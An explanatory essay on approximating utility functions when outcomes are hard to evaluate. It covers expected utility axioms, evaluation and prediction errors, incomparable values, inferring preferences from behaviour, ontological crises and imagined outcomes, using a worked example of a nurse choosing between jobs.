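# Approximating a utility function when outcomes are hard to evaluate

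## What a utility function is and what approximating one involves

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is for some agent, so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher number on average. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires bear on choice, but economists and moral philosophers use it too. Someone with an exact utility function and the right probabilities could make any decision by arithmetic, but nobody has such a function. People choosing between careers, treatments or policies use rougher numbers instead, or use rules and comparisons in place of numbers. These substitutes approximate the exact function to the extent that they lead to the choices it would favour.

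### Options, outcomes and preferences

Suppose Ruth, a nurse, has two job offers: a permanent post at the hospital in her own town, and a post at a young software firm in a city four hours away. The firm will either grow and give her the most interesting work of her life, or fold within the year and leave her unemployed in a place where she knows nobody. The two offers are her *options*. The *outcomes* are the complete ways things could turn out, as far as she cares about them. For simplicity, there are only three: the settled hospital life, the thriving firm and the failed firm. Ruth cannot choose the thriving firm directly, only an option that may lead to it.

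Someone *prefers* one thing to another if they judge it more desirable, and is *indifferent* between them if they judge the two equally desirable. Ruth ranks the thriving firm first, the hospital second and the failed firm last. This ranking alone does not determine which offer she should accept, because the second offer could lead to either the best outcome or the worst.

An outcome has to be complete, meaning that its description includes everything that matters to the person choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so drinking lemonade is not yet an outcome. Drinking lemonade in hot weather is closer, and if it matters who shares the drink, the description should include the company too.

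In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers everything that motivates an agent, from bodily cravings to moral commitments, and not just pleasure or self-interest. If Ruth cares more about her patients than about her own comfort, her utility function reflects that. Utility also differs from money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 observation that a rich man, but not a pauper, could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average whoever holds it, so the difference must lie in how much the ducats are worth to each man.

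### From order to distance

An *ordinal* utility function only ranks options. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we could assign the three drinks utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 0 and −8. Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and others held that choices could reveal only a ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Hicks and Roy Allen went further in 1934 and argued that economists should drop any stronger notion of utility.

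When an agent is uncertain what will happen, a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine the right choice. Suppose the chance of rain is 60% and a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella. She most prefers to be dry with her hands free, then dry and carrying the umbrella, then wet. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this example, these outcomes first have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Changing the utilities to 8, 4 and 2 keeps the same ranking, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

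The walker needs a *cardinal* utility function, which represents how much better the first outcome is than the second, compared with how much better the second is than the third. The philosopher Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that these comparisons can be worked out from an agent's preferences among gambles, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944.

Applied to Ruth, it works as follows. Give her best outcome, the thriving firm, the number 1, and her worst, the failed firm, the number 0. Now imagine that she could have either the hospital life for certain or a gamble that yields the thriving firm with some probability and the failed firm otherwise. At a 99% chance of the thriving firm she takes the gamble. At 5% she takes the hospital. Somewhere in between lies a point at which she is indifferent, and suppose that it is 70%. The gamble is then worth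 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and since the hospital life is exactly as good to her as the gamble, its utility is 0.7 too. (Putting such questions to real people is a measuring method with troubles of its own.)

The same reasoning gives utilities to outcomes better or worse than the two fixed points. If Ruth would be indifferent between the thriving firm for certain and an even chance of a dream post abroad or the failed firm, then half the utility of the dream post equals 1, so its utility is 2. Serious illness would be worse than the failed firm. If she would be indifferent between the failed firm for certain and an 80% chance of the thriving firm with a 20% chance of illness, then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × *u* = 0, where *u* is the utility of illness, so *u* = −4.

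The calculation assumes that Ruth ranks gambles by their average utility, which may look circular because her utilities are what it is meant to find. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that the calculation applies the rule backwards. We normally use the rule to work out the best choice from desires and beliefs, but here we use it to work out desires from choices and known probabilities. Any measurement of something unobservable relies on this kind of assumption about how it relates to what we can observe. The assumption could be false of a particular agent. Someone might rank the hospital between the two other outcomes and yet prefer it to every gamble between them, however favourable, and the method can't assign the hospital a utility for that person.

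### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave four axioms that an agent's preferences must satisfy for the method to succeed. The axioms are about gambles, and a sure outcome counts as a gamble with a single prize.

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. (Preferences that leave some pairs unranked are incomplete.)
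- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some mixture of a chance of A and a chance of C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A.

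They also assume that a gamble whose prize is another gamble is as good as a single gamble with the same overall probability of each final outcome. Some textbooks count this as a fifth axiom.

By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent always ranks gambles by their *expected utility*. For an option A this is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × u(o)

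where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, and P_A(o) is the probability of *o* if the agent chooses A.

An example shows why the axioms lead to an average. Suppose an option gives Ruth a 50% chance of the thriving firm, a 30% chance of the hospital life and a 20% chance of the failed firm. By Continuity, some gamble between her best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the hospital life, and for Ruth it is the one with a 70% chance of the best. By Independence, she can replace the hospital life with that gamble without making the option better or worse. The option then has only two possible outcomes, the thriving firm and the failed firm. Her total chance of the thriving firm is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.71, which is also the option's expected utility. Any option can be reduced in this way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and a larger chance of the best is better. The option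 is therefore slightly better for Ruth than the hospital life for certain, at 0.71 against 0.7. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proved the function's existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of an argument.

Ruth's utility function is unique except for its zero and its unit, which we set arbitrarily by giving her worst outcome 0 and her best 1. If we multiply all her utilities by 100 and add 20, the failed firm, the hospital and the thriving firm get 20, 90 and 120. The hospital is still 70% of the way up, and every option keeps its place in the ranking. In general, *u* and *a* × *u* + *b* are the same utility function in different units, for any positive *a* and any *b*. Temperature scales work the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so we can't call the warmer day "twice as hot", but equal differences on one scale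 are equal differences on the other. Ruth's utilities therefore don't make the dream post "twice as good" as the thriving firm. We also can't compare them with another person's. A colleague with the same three utilities might regard the failed firm as a nuisance, while Ruth regards it as a catastrophe.

### Final outcomes and the situations on the way to them

People want many things because of what those things lead to. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone wants a hammer so that they can hang a picture, and the desire depends on a belief that the hammer will work. The hammer has *instrumental value*, as do savings, qualifications and, for Ruth, the contract with the software firm.

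The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey wrote down how such values arise. Let *p* be a situation that could develop in several mutually exclusive ways, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Then the desirability of *p* is the average of theirs, weighted by how likely each is once *p* obtains:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

If the firm has a 60% chance of thriving, having its contract is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 to Ruth. If she then reads that the firm has lost its largest customer and lowers the chance to 30%, the contract is worth 0.3. The utilities of the thriving firm and the failed firm remain 1 and 0, because the news doesn't change how good either would be. Jeffrey used "desirability" for both the utility of a final outcome and the value of an intermediate situation, and his formula applies at every level. When approximating a utility function, it helps to distinguish the two, because the first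 depends on what the agent cares about, while the second also depends on a forecast.

### Describing choices and guiding them

Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use expected utility theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices. Explanation and prediction require a utility function that *describes* choices. An observer who knows enough of Ruth's choices can fit numbers to them and forecast her next one, even if Ruth has never heard of utility. To prescribe a choice, the function must *guide* Ruth, so she needs numbers she can consult before she decides.

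The theorem supplies the descriptive kind. It starts from an agent whose preferences already cover every gamble. Such an agent would have little use for the numbers, since she already knows which option she prefers. Ruth, by contrast, has no settled view about the two offers. She has some idea of how good each outcome would be and hopes to use it to choose between the offers.

That does not require her to calculate before every act. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers someone walking to a shop for soap, who could at any moment turn round, start running or hum the national anthem, with consequences that might differ considerably in the long run. The expected-utility rule specifies which act is best given the walker's beliefs and desires, but not how the walker arrives at it. A habit that reliably produces the best act satisfies the rule as well as a calculation would. So an approximation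 can be a procedure that uses no numbers. If it does use numbers, the one an agent uses in place of an outcome's utility is a *utility estimate*.

### Evaluation error and prediction error

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to gambles whose probabilities are given, but Ruth has to supply her own. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this case in 1954. He separated outcomes, which an agent wants or fears, from states of the world, which the agent is uncertain about, and proved that suitably orderly preferences determine both a set of probabilities and a utility function. An agent who estimates these can get either one wrong. An *evaluation error* is a mistake about how good a given outcome would be. A *prediction error* is a mistake about which outcome an option will lead to. If the agent thinks in probabilities, a prediction error is a probability that is too high or too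 low.

Suppose the hospital life really has utility 0.7 for Ruth and the firm really has a 60% chance of thriving. Then the hospital is the better choice, with an expected utility of 0.7 against 0.6 for the firm.

| Ruth's estimates | Utility of hospital life | Chance that the firm thrives | Expected utility of joining the firm | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.7 | 60% | 0.6 | Hospital |
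| Evaluation error only | 0.5 | 60% | 0.6 | Firm |
| Prediction error only | 0.7 | 80% | 0.8 | Firm |
| Both errors | 0.5 | 40% | 0.4 | Hospital |

In the second row, Ruth knows the firm's prospects but expects the hospital to be duller than she would find it. In the third, she values every outcome correctly but is too hopeful about the firm. Either mistake alone leads her to choose the city, which lowers her expected utility by 0.1. In the last row, she makes two mistakes and still chooses well, because she underestimates the hospital and the firm by the same 0.2, so the hospital stays 0.1 ahead. A good choice is therefore weak evidence that the estimates behind it were good. A bad result is also weak evidence of bad estimates, because a firm with a 60% chance of thriving fails four times in ten, even when the person who joined it judged the outcomes and the odds correctly.

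Ruth could improve her prediction by studying the firm's accounts, and a month on the ward might correct her evaluation, but neither remedy would fix the other error. It is harder to say what makes an evaluation mistaken. If utilities measure Ruth's own preferences, her first guess is mistaken when it differs from the indifference point she would settle on with a full and accurate view of the outcome. The philosopher John Broome takes utilities to measure what is objectively better, so on his view she could be mistaken even after full reflection.

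Whether a mistake counts as a prediction error or an evaluation error also depends on how finely the outcomes are described. Suppose Ruth takes the hospital post and finds that the night shifts exhaust her. If she had listed "hospital life with exhausting nights" as an outcome and thought it unlikely, she made a prediction error. If she had listed only "hospital life" and given it a number without thinking of the nights, she made an evaluation error.

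When someone puts a single number on an intermediate situation, neither they nor anyone else can tell from that number whether an error lies in the probabilities or in the values of the outcomes. Suppose that Ruth, without working through the possibilities, feels that the firm's contract is worth about 0.75, when its correct value is 0.6. She may be valuing both outcomes correctly but putting the firm's chance of success at 75% instead of 60%. Or she may have the chances right but be valuing failure at 0.375 instead of 0, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.375 is also 0.75.

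## Why an exact utility function cannot be obtained

Ruth had only three outcomes, so a single question about a gamble was enough to complete her utility function. Real decisions have far more outcomes, which is the most obvious obstacle. A person may also have no preference between some of them. An observer can't work out someone's preferences from their behaviour alone, and people care about things that they can't describe precisely enough to score. More time or a faster computer would reduce some of these difficulties, but others make it unclear whether an exact function exists at all.

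### The number of outcomes

Suppose Ruth describes her possible lives using 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether she enjoys her work, whether she lives near her parents and whether she owns a house. Each feature doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes. Ten more features would bring the number above a billion.

Ruth could rank the outcomes by comparing them two at a time. Without ties, each comparison has two possible answers, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ rankings. But *N* outcomes can be ordered in *N*! ways, where *N*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *N*. Ruth therefore needs at least log₂(*N*!) comparisons to be sure of finding the right order. For 20 features, that is about 19.5 million comparisons, which would take her about eighteen and a half years at one every ten seconds, eight hours a day. She would then have only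 a ranking. For a cardinal function, she would also have to find a point of indifference for every outcome between the best and the worst, as she did for the hospital.

All this assumes that her preferences have no structure. If each feature adds a fixed amount to her utility whatever the others are, 20 numbers determine all the million or so utilities. If pairs of features can also interact, as hot weather and lemonade do, she needs another 190 numbers, one for each pair, for a total of 210. The number of outcomes is therefore a strong objection to listing utilities one by one, but only a weak objection to using a formula. To use a formula, Ruth has to assume that its structure matches her preferences. She can test this on a sample of outcomes, but she could easily miss an interaction among four or five features.

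### Pairs that nobody can rank

The count also assumes that every comparison has an answer, as the Completeness axiom requires. Philosophers who doubt this often call values incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes two uses of the word. Some authors apply it where we can rank two things but can't say how far apart they are, as when oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal but not by any definite amount. Others, including the philosopher Joseph Raz, apply it only where even a ranking is impossible, and only this kind of incommensurability violates Completeness.

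The main evidence for such failures is the *small-improvement argument*, which Raz used and Chang (2002) developed in *The possibility of parity*. Someone might consider a career in accounting and a career in skydiving and find neither better. If the two were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. Adding £500 a year to the accountant's salary clearly improves the accounting career, but the person still doesn't find it better than skydiving. The original careers therefore weren't equally good, and since neither was better, none of the three usual relations holds between them.

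Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation, called being "on a par". Two careers on a par are still comparable, which she supports with a second argument, the chaining argument. Mozart is comparable with a talentless sculptor, because he was clearly the better artist. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that runs from the talentless one to Michelangelo. If no single small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, even though neither was better and they weren't exactly equal. A critic can reject the premise about small steps, because the argument resembles the ancient paradox in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else.

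The most common reply to the small-improvement argument is that such pairs are hard to judge. One career may really be better, but the person can't tell which, so £500 is too little to settle the matter. John Broome instead argues that "better than" is vague, so in some cases there is no definite answer, just as there may be none to whether a man is bald. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*, defend full comparability on linguistic grounds. They argue that every comparative in natural language obeys the same principle: if it applies to two things at all, one is at least as tall, as heavy or as good as the other. Without this principle, they say, we couldn't explain why several patterns of inference seem plainly valid.

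These replies are stronger if utilities measure what is objectively better than if they measure the person's own preferences, because a person can miss the truth about which option is better. Even if skydiving is the better career, someone who has reflected at length and still doesn't favour it may have no preference for an observer to find. The suggestion that a small raise is too little to notice is also less convincing when the raise is large. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines versions of the argument that use huge improvements.

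Incomplete preferences don't rule out a utility function altogether. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann worked out what remains of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without Completeness. If preferences satisfy suitable versions of the other axioms, there is still a function that gives an option a higher expected utility whenever the agent prefers it. But the reverse no longer holds, because a higher number doesn't imply a preference. Suppose the function gives accounting 0.60 and the better-paid version 0.61. It has to put those two in that order, but if the person ranks skydiving against neither of them, it could give skydiving 0.55, 0.605 or 0.65, as far as these three careers are concerned. Each number ranks skydiving against accounting in a way that the person doesn't. So someone with incomplete preferences has many utility functions that fit equally well, and they differ by more than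 their zero and unit. (How to choose between unranked options is a separate problem.)

### What behaviour leaves open

Someone who can't rank two options may choose one today and the other tomorrow. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that an observer who assumes she has a complete ranking will take these reversals for mistakes and think her irrational. Inferring preferences from choices requires deciding which choices reflect what the person wants and which are errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone isn't enough to decide this.

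They start by assuming that we know everything Ruth would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any real observer knows. This complete record is her *policy*. To explain it, we need a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function gives a number to each act in each situation and represents what she wants. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all her good sense and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain Ruth if applying the planner to the reward function produces her policy.

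Any reward function can be part of such an explanation if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces Ruth's policy. Suppose Ruth really longs for adventure but is too afraid of change to seek it. The table compares that explanation with four others that fit her behaviour equally well.

| Explanation | What Ruth wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Adventure, and security to a lesser extent | Sensibly on the whole, but fear of change distorts her choices |
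| Indifferent | Nothing: every act has reward 0 | She follows her policy whatever she wants |
| Greedy | Exactly the acts she performs: reward 1 for those, 0 for all others | She always takes the act with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid the acts she performs: reward −1 for those, 0 for all others | She always takes the act with the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed | The exact opposite of the plausible wants | She acts as the plausible planner would if her wants were reversed |

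The last row works by double negation. Let *p* be the plausible planner and *R* the plausible reward function. Define a new planner, −*p*, which reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then applies *p*. If we give it −*R*, it turns −*R* back into *R* and produces the same acts as before:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = Ruth's policy

A woman who wants adventure but pursues it imperfectly can behave exactly like one who hates adventure but is very bad at avoiding it.

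Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation makes the problem worse. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function reproduces Ruth's policy, so no explanation that fits her can be much simpler than the policy itself. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Simplicity also can't separate the reversed explanation from the plausible one, because the reversed explanation only adds two minus signs.

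The plausible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to describe Ruth's biases exactly. In one experiment that the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify the size of every such effect in every situation. It would also have to settle which choices count as mistakes, and people disagree about that. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational. People gave different answers, and some changed theirs after hearing an argument for the other side.

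There is a proof that the rival explanations fit and are about as simple as possible in any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. The claim that the plausible explanation is more complicated is a conjecture with qualitative support. Someone could invent a language that gives the plausible explanation a one-character name, but that would build a preference for it into the language. Whether or not the conjecture holds, the ambiguity is far more serious than the free choice of zero and unit, which never changes a decision, because anyone who tried to help Ruth by satisfying the anti-greedy or the reversed wants would harm her.

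Asking Ruth what she wants doesn't solve the problem, since her answers are behaviour too. They are evidence of her wants only if we assume that she knows them and reports them honestly. We make such assumptions constantly in everyday life, and we often agree about what other people want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which nobody could have learned from observation alone. With enough of these assumptions, we can again infer wants from behaviour, but the resulting utility function depends on the assumptions as well as on the person.

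Even a perfectly rational agent's choices would not fully reveal its utility function. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, notes that he values the happiness of people he will never meet or affect. His choices therefore cannot show how much he values their happiness. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes the same point about human concerns in general, and infers that anyone learning values from behaviour must predict most of them from a limited sample.

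### Saying what the outcomes are

Armstrong has since proposed building a person's utility function from *partial preferences*. A partial preference, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor", compares situations in a simplified mental picture where only one thing varies. His method would extend each partial preference to cover every possible universe and then combine them. In a reply, the researcher Wei Dai doubted that anyone could carry out the first step. Dai values positive conscious experiences. This preference is clear enough for a person who is laughing or in pain, but Dai can't apply it to an arbitrary physical system without first solving the hard philosophical problem of how to tell whether the system contains a mind having such an experience.

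Armstrong accepted that existing techniques couldn't do this. He thought the difficulty arose earlier, in working out what the ideas in someone's mental picture refer to. He suggested using an idea's usual associations. Someone who prefers "natural" products usually associates them with health, tradition and a lack of pollution, and those ideas still make sense in places where "natural" no longer does. This works as long as the associations favor the same choice. If a traditional product turns out to be less healthy than a new one, the old preference for "natural" products doesn't determine which to choose.

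A similar problem arises when an agent learns that the world isn't made of what it thought. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or sharply defined objects, its goal refers to things that may no longer appear in its description of the world. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* (an ontology is an agent's account of what exists) and notes that humans face such crises too.

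De Blanc proposes a way to translate the old utility function and tries it on a very small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program looks for mappings between the old and new positions, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. In the best result of ten runs, the two ends matched the two ends, the new second position matched the old second, and the new fourth matched the old third. The new middle position matched the old second and third with a probability of about one half each. Carrying the old utilities across gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other position 0, as we'd expect.

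The example works well partly because the agent's goal is an end position. If the agent had wanted to be in the second position, the same mapping would give utility 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the new middle one. Nothing in the agent's original preferences implies that the middle position is half as good. That number comes from the translation method, and another method might produce a different one. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

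Wentworth argues that the difficulty arises even when nobody changes their theory of the world. People value things like other people, trees and friendships, which they infer from what they see and hear, rather than patterns of light on the retina or, for the most part, arrangements of molecules. Yet they want the real things and not just the appearance of them. A parent, for example, wants a child to be happy and not just to smile. So a person's utility function seems to take the actual state of the world as its input, but described in terms from that person's own picture of it. The *pointers problem*, as Wentworth calls it, is to say which things in the world, if any, those terms point to.

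Sometimes the terms people use to describe what they want refer to nothing in the world. If someone wants the ghosts in their house to be happy and there are no ghosts, no fact about the house determines whether they have what they want. Other terms clearly do correspond to something. Trees have so much in common that examining one helps us predict what the next will be like, and even an alien could notice this. Most of what Ruth cares about is closer to trees than to ghosts, so the pointers problem does little to prevent her from comparing two jobs. It matters much more when someone has to decide how much weight to give insects' experiences, because the answer may depend on what "experience" refers to, which is uncertain.

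### Doing without complete worlds

One response to these difficulties is to stop assigning utilities to complete worlds. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues against a combination of three assumptions that he calls *reductive utility*. The first is that beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe. The second is that a utility function assigns a number to each configuration. The third is that this function is computable, meaning that a program could calculate the utility of any world from its description, to any desired accuracy.

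His example against the third assumption is a button that you may push on any day you like. You get 10 units of utility if you ever push it, and −10 if you never do. We can represent each possible history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day you push the button and a 0 for every other day. A program could search the string for a 1 and print 10 when it found one. But if the string contained only zeros, the program would search forever, because no finite number of zeros rules out a later 1. This simple preference therefore has no computable utility function.

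Demski's alternative comes from Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. We applied Jeffrey's formula to Ruth by starting from final outcomes and working back, but Demski points out that the formula doesn't need final outcomes. An agent can assign values directly to propositions such as "I join the firm", as long as each proposition's value equals the weighted average of the values of its more detailed versions. Those versions may themselves have more detailed versions, without end.

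In the case of the button, the agent only needs a probability *q* that it will ever push it. The expected utility is then 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10. Suppose the agent starts with a 50% chance of never pushing the button, a 25% chance of pushing it on the first day, 12.5% on the second, and so on, halving each time. At the start *q* is one half, and the expected utility is 0. After one day without a push, *q* falls to a third and the expected utility to about −3.3. After three such days they are one ninth and about −7.8. The agent can work out each of these numbers, although no program can compute the utility of every complete history. (In practice, such an agent would simply push the button at once.)

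A critical review published with the essay agrees that the choice of ontology is a problem, but finds the proposed solution incomplete because Demski doesn't say in what language the agent forms its propositions. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs preferences like the one about the button, and shows that working with propositions doesn't always make the calculation possible. If a randomly chosen computer program runs in the background, and the button goes down on the day the program finishes, if it ever does, then no method can compute the probability that the button ever goes down. Demski later acknowledged that he had combined separate points for illustration, and that the idea of assigning values directly to events doesn't depend on the argument about computability.

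The argument about computability matters little to someone with a finite life and a finite number of choices. The other argument applies more widely, but it is directed against a narrower view than the essay's title suggests. Ruth's outcomes covered everything she cares about, not complete physical worlds, and expected utility theory works well with outcomes described at that level. Demski argues that she may not have even that complete a description, and can still compare the two jobs.

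### Whether there is anything to approximate

In one sense, everyone has a utility function, because we can always define one that rewards exactly the acts a person performs. The greedy explanation of Ruth does this, and it would fit a sleepwalker or a falling stone just as well. Because it fits any behaviour, we can't use it to predict what someone will do next or to identify an act as a mistake.

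The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem avoids this triviality by fixing the outcomes in advance. If someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over milk and milk over tea, no utility function on the three drinks fits those choices. But if we treat "milk when I could have had tea" and "milk when I could have had coffee" as different outcomes, a utility function fits again. Whether a person has a utility function therefore depends partly on how finely we describe the outcomes. The serious dispute is about a function that could guide someone's choices and that an estimate could get wrong.

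On Broome's view, utilities measure what is objectively better, so such a function could exist whatever anyone prefers. Armstrong denies that a person already has a utility function to be discovered. He says that none of the theories that posit one comes with an effective method for finding it. He thinks we construct the function from a person's partial preferences and their preferences about what sort of person to be. This requires some arbitrary choices, such as how much weight to give to preferences about strange and extreme situations. He chooses a utility function over other structures mainly because he expects it to be more stable in an agent that can modify itself. On this view, two people could follow reasonable methods and construct different functions for Ruth. An evaluation error would then be an error relative to one of those functions, and no further fact would determine which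 was really hers.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as basic. They grant that economics has had enormous success in modelling people as utility maximisers. But they argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as the thought that a job would be dishonest or an act unkind, and that a utility function leaves these out. A utility function also assumes that people can always trade one value off against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore favour models that allow several scales or a partial ranking, and would use single reward functions only for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs.

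*Against utility functions* recommends dropping the term from discussions of human ethics because some people come to believe they know their own utility function and then draw bizarre conclusions from it. *Conceptual problems with utility functions* argues that values are part of the process of deciding, not only an input to it. Its example is a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Real players settle on one of many possible divisions by appealing to fairness. A commenter replied that we could simply add fairness to each player's utility function. We could, but if we can only say how much to add after seeing what the players do, the function describes their decision and can't have helped them make it.

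Armstrong's defence of approximation doesn't depend on the utility function being unique. He imagines a badly constructed one that favours abolishing all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful and people prefer to avoid pain. Almost everyone has strong preferences against total loneliness, so any function that gives a person's preferences proper weight will rank that outcome low, even if it is otherwise a poor approximation. Someone who can't rank accounting against skydiving can still rank both above a life without company. An approximation can therefore be correct about outcomes that are far apart. For the choice between the two careers, different constructions may give different answers, and the person's preferences may not make either correct.

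## Judging outcomes by imagining them

People who have no utility function to consult can still picture an outcome and treat their feelings about it as evidence of its value. Ruth might picture a Tuesday in the hospital job, with the early bus, the ward and lunch with colleagues she has known for years. She then pictures the same Tuesday with more interesting work, feels excited, and concludes that interesting work would make her life better. This method takes seconds and needs no numbers. But the imagined scene leaves out most of her life, and she feels the excitement now, not on the Tuesday, so her reaction may be a poor guide to the outcome's utility.

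### Partial preferences and one-step hypotheticals

The result of Ruth's comparison is what Armstrong calls a partial preference. He describes its parts in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. A mental model contains some *properties*, such as how interesting Ruth's work is and how near her friends live. A *state* gives values to some of the properties and leaves the others open. A judgement, *J*, then compares two states:

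J(interesting work and friends nearby, dull work and friends nearby) > 0

The sign of *J* shows which state Ruth prefers, and the magnitude of *J* shows how strongly. Swapping the two states reverses the sign. *J* is undefined for the many pairs of states she has never compared.

In Armstrong's example, X is sleeping with Y, and their friend A either knows this or wrongly thinks that Y is sleeping with Z. Someone who values honesty may judge it worse if A is wrong. The model contains nothing about anyone's job or health, so this preference doesn't determine whether A's peace of mind would justify a lie.

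Ruth's preference has the same limits. It compares interesting work with dull work while her friends stay nearby, but the software firm is four hours away from them. To apply the preference to her actual choice, she has to assume that interesting work would be worth as much to her in a city where she knows nobody. (Combining many partial preferences into one scale is a separate problem.)

Most of a person's partial preferences are not in their mind at any given moment. While Armstrong was writing his post, he wasn't thinking about his politics or his taste in music, though he could have answered a question about either at once. So he counts what a person *would* think if prompted. A *hypothetical* is a brief intervention, such as a friend's question or an email, that would lead someone to use a mental model and make a judgement within it, even if they didn't say it aloud. A *one-step hypothetical*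 raises an issue that is new to them, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe. The relevant judgement is their first one, not the one they would reach if they were cleverer.

The interventions have to be brief because questions can change what people want. Armstrong devised the procedure for an AI system that is supposed to learn someone's preferences without altering them, so he counts only the first intervention in a short period, such as a week. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) considers someone's attitude to a violin, and thinks a questioner could ask one or two questions before the attitude changed and distorted the later answers. A commenter asked whether the original answers might be the distorted ones. If Ruth's utilities are the ones she would settle on after full reflection, her first reaction is only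 provisional. But a questioner who chooses what she reflects on can also influence her conclusions, so that her later answers partly reflect what the questioner wanted to hear.

Armstrong expects even first reactions to vary with the phrasing and timing of a question, and to conflict more often on unfamiliar issues than on everyday ones, though not at random. People can also be wrong about what they will want later. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes someone who wants apples today and would want oranges tomorrow, but who believes today that they will still want apples tomorrow. If we ask them today, they will sincerely give the wrong answer. Armstrong takes this as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over time.

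### How a few scenes stand in for many outcomes

Ruth pictured a single Tuesday, but each job could turn out in a vast number of ways. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) treat each imagined outcome as a sample. A person imagines a few outcomes of an option and averages their utilities to estimate the option's expected utility. If each outcome comes to mind as often as it would really happen, the estimate is correct on average. However, a small sample usually misses outcomes that are rare but very important.

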